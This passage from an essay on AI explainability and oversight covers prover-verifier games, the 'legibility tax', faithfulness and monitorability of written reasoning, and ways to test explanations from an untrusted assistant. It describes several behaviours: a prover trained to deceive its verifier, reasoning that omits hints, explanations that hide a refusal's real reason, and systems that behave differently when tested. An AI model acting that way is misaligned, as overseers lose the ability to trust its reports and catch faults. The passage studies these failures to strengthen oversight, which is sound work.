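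The researchers then set up a game. A small model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game starts again. In the ideal result, two conditions hold:

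- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover trying to fool it.

The trained models met these conditions only approximately, but by the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the answers were considerably more accurate. The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

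The game also produced an increasingly skilled deceiver. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training continued. This version of the game also needs problems with known answers, so developers would struggle to use it where it would help most.

Legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the legible model at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this "legibility tax" by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their own tests with smaller models, the solver got 57.0 percent of answers right and the translator 56.9 percent, while a single model trained to do both got 22.3 percent. They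 note that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver, which happened in 99.8 percent of test cases. A translation could therefore use a different method from the solver's and still count as faithful. This is harmless for arithmetic because a reader can check the new method. But if the solver were choosing which loans to approve, the translation could hide the real reason for a refusal. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

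Automated tests of readability may not show what people can understand, because a description that is clear to an AI agent could still be unclear to a human operator. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models that an AI system developed for other AI agents to interpret. Language models judged how interpretable these models were, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well this measures interpretability for people.

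### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning could serve as an explanation of the answer. Researchers can partly test whether it is faithful by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so more detail was not a sign of faithfulness.

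A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful to a supervisor. Researchers use "monitorability" for how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Monitoring tends to work better on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, because the writing is then part of the calculation and the model can leave less out.

Developers can't count on a model's written reasoning staying as informative as it is now, because a later model may be able to do internally what an earlier one had to write out. A company that relied on reading an earlier model's reasoning would have to test whether that method still caught the problems it cared about in the later one.

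### Testing an explanation without trusting its source

Operators can test an explanation by using it to predict what the system will do. Suppose a water company asks its pump operators to predict the pump speed a controller will set for 100 new sets of readings. Operators who have read an AI assistant's explanation of the controller get 80 right, and similar operators who have not get 60. The explanation seems to have taught them something, whatever the assistant's motives. The company could also give a third group an equally fluent explanation that it knows to be false. If they get 80 right too, the improvement came from something other than the content, perhaps from paying closer attention.

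The study of the grandmasters was partly a test of this kind, because the players had to predict AlphaZero's move in new positions. It would have been stronger if some players had studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions. The test is still better evidence of understanding than the players' comments that the ideas were "clever" or "very nice", which could be just as true of a misleading explanation.

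Choosing an intervention is usually a harder test of an explanation. The operator uses the explanation to decide what to change and writes down the expected result before making the change. If the pump slowed because demand fell, raising the demand figure should speed it up, and changing the time of day should do little. Gao and colleagues similarly predicted that a long list would make their model leave out a bracket. Causal abstraction applies the same idea to the inside of a network. The person checking has to choose the cases, because a dishonest assistant could pick ones where a false explanation works.

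These tests cover only the conditions that someone tries. An assistant could explain a controller accurately in every ordinary situation and leave out what it does in a drought. A system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. More test cases help catch common failures, but even a large number of them can miss a rare failure in an explanation, just as a long record of operation without failures can miss a rare fault in a system.

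Some predictions are too dangerous or expensive to test. A general can't start a war to find out whether an AI system has correctly explained how its drones will behave in one. He could test the explanation in a simulation, but he would need reasons to trust the simulation, and in Christiano's story machines would probably have built that too. He might still be able to test small parts of the system, such as one drone's response to a lost signal, but those tests would not show what a billion drones would do together.

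People also need to be able to tell whether a prediction has come true. In Christiano's story, they can take a factory apart and follow a component along the supply chain, but they can't tell what the component is for. If an AI system told them it was a valve, an engineer could connect it to a pipe and see whether it stopped the flow. But if the system said the component helped coordinate a market in which other machines traded parts, they might not know what evidence would show that this was false.
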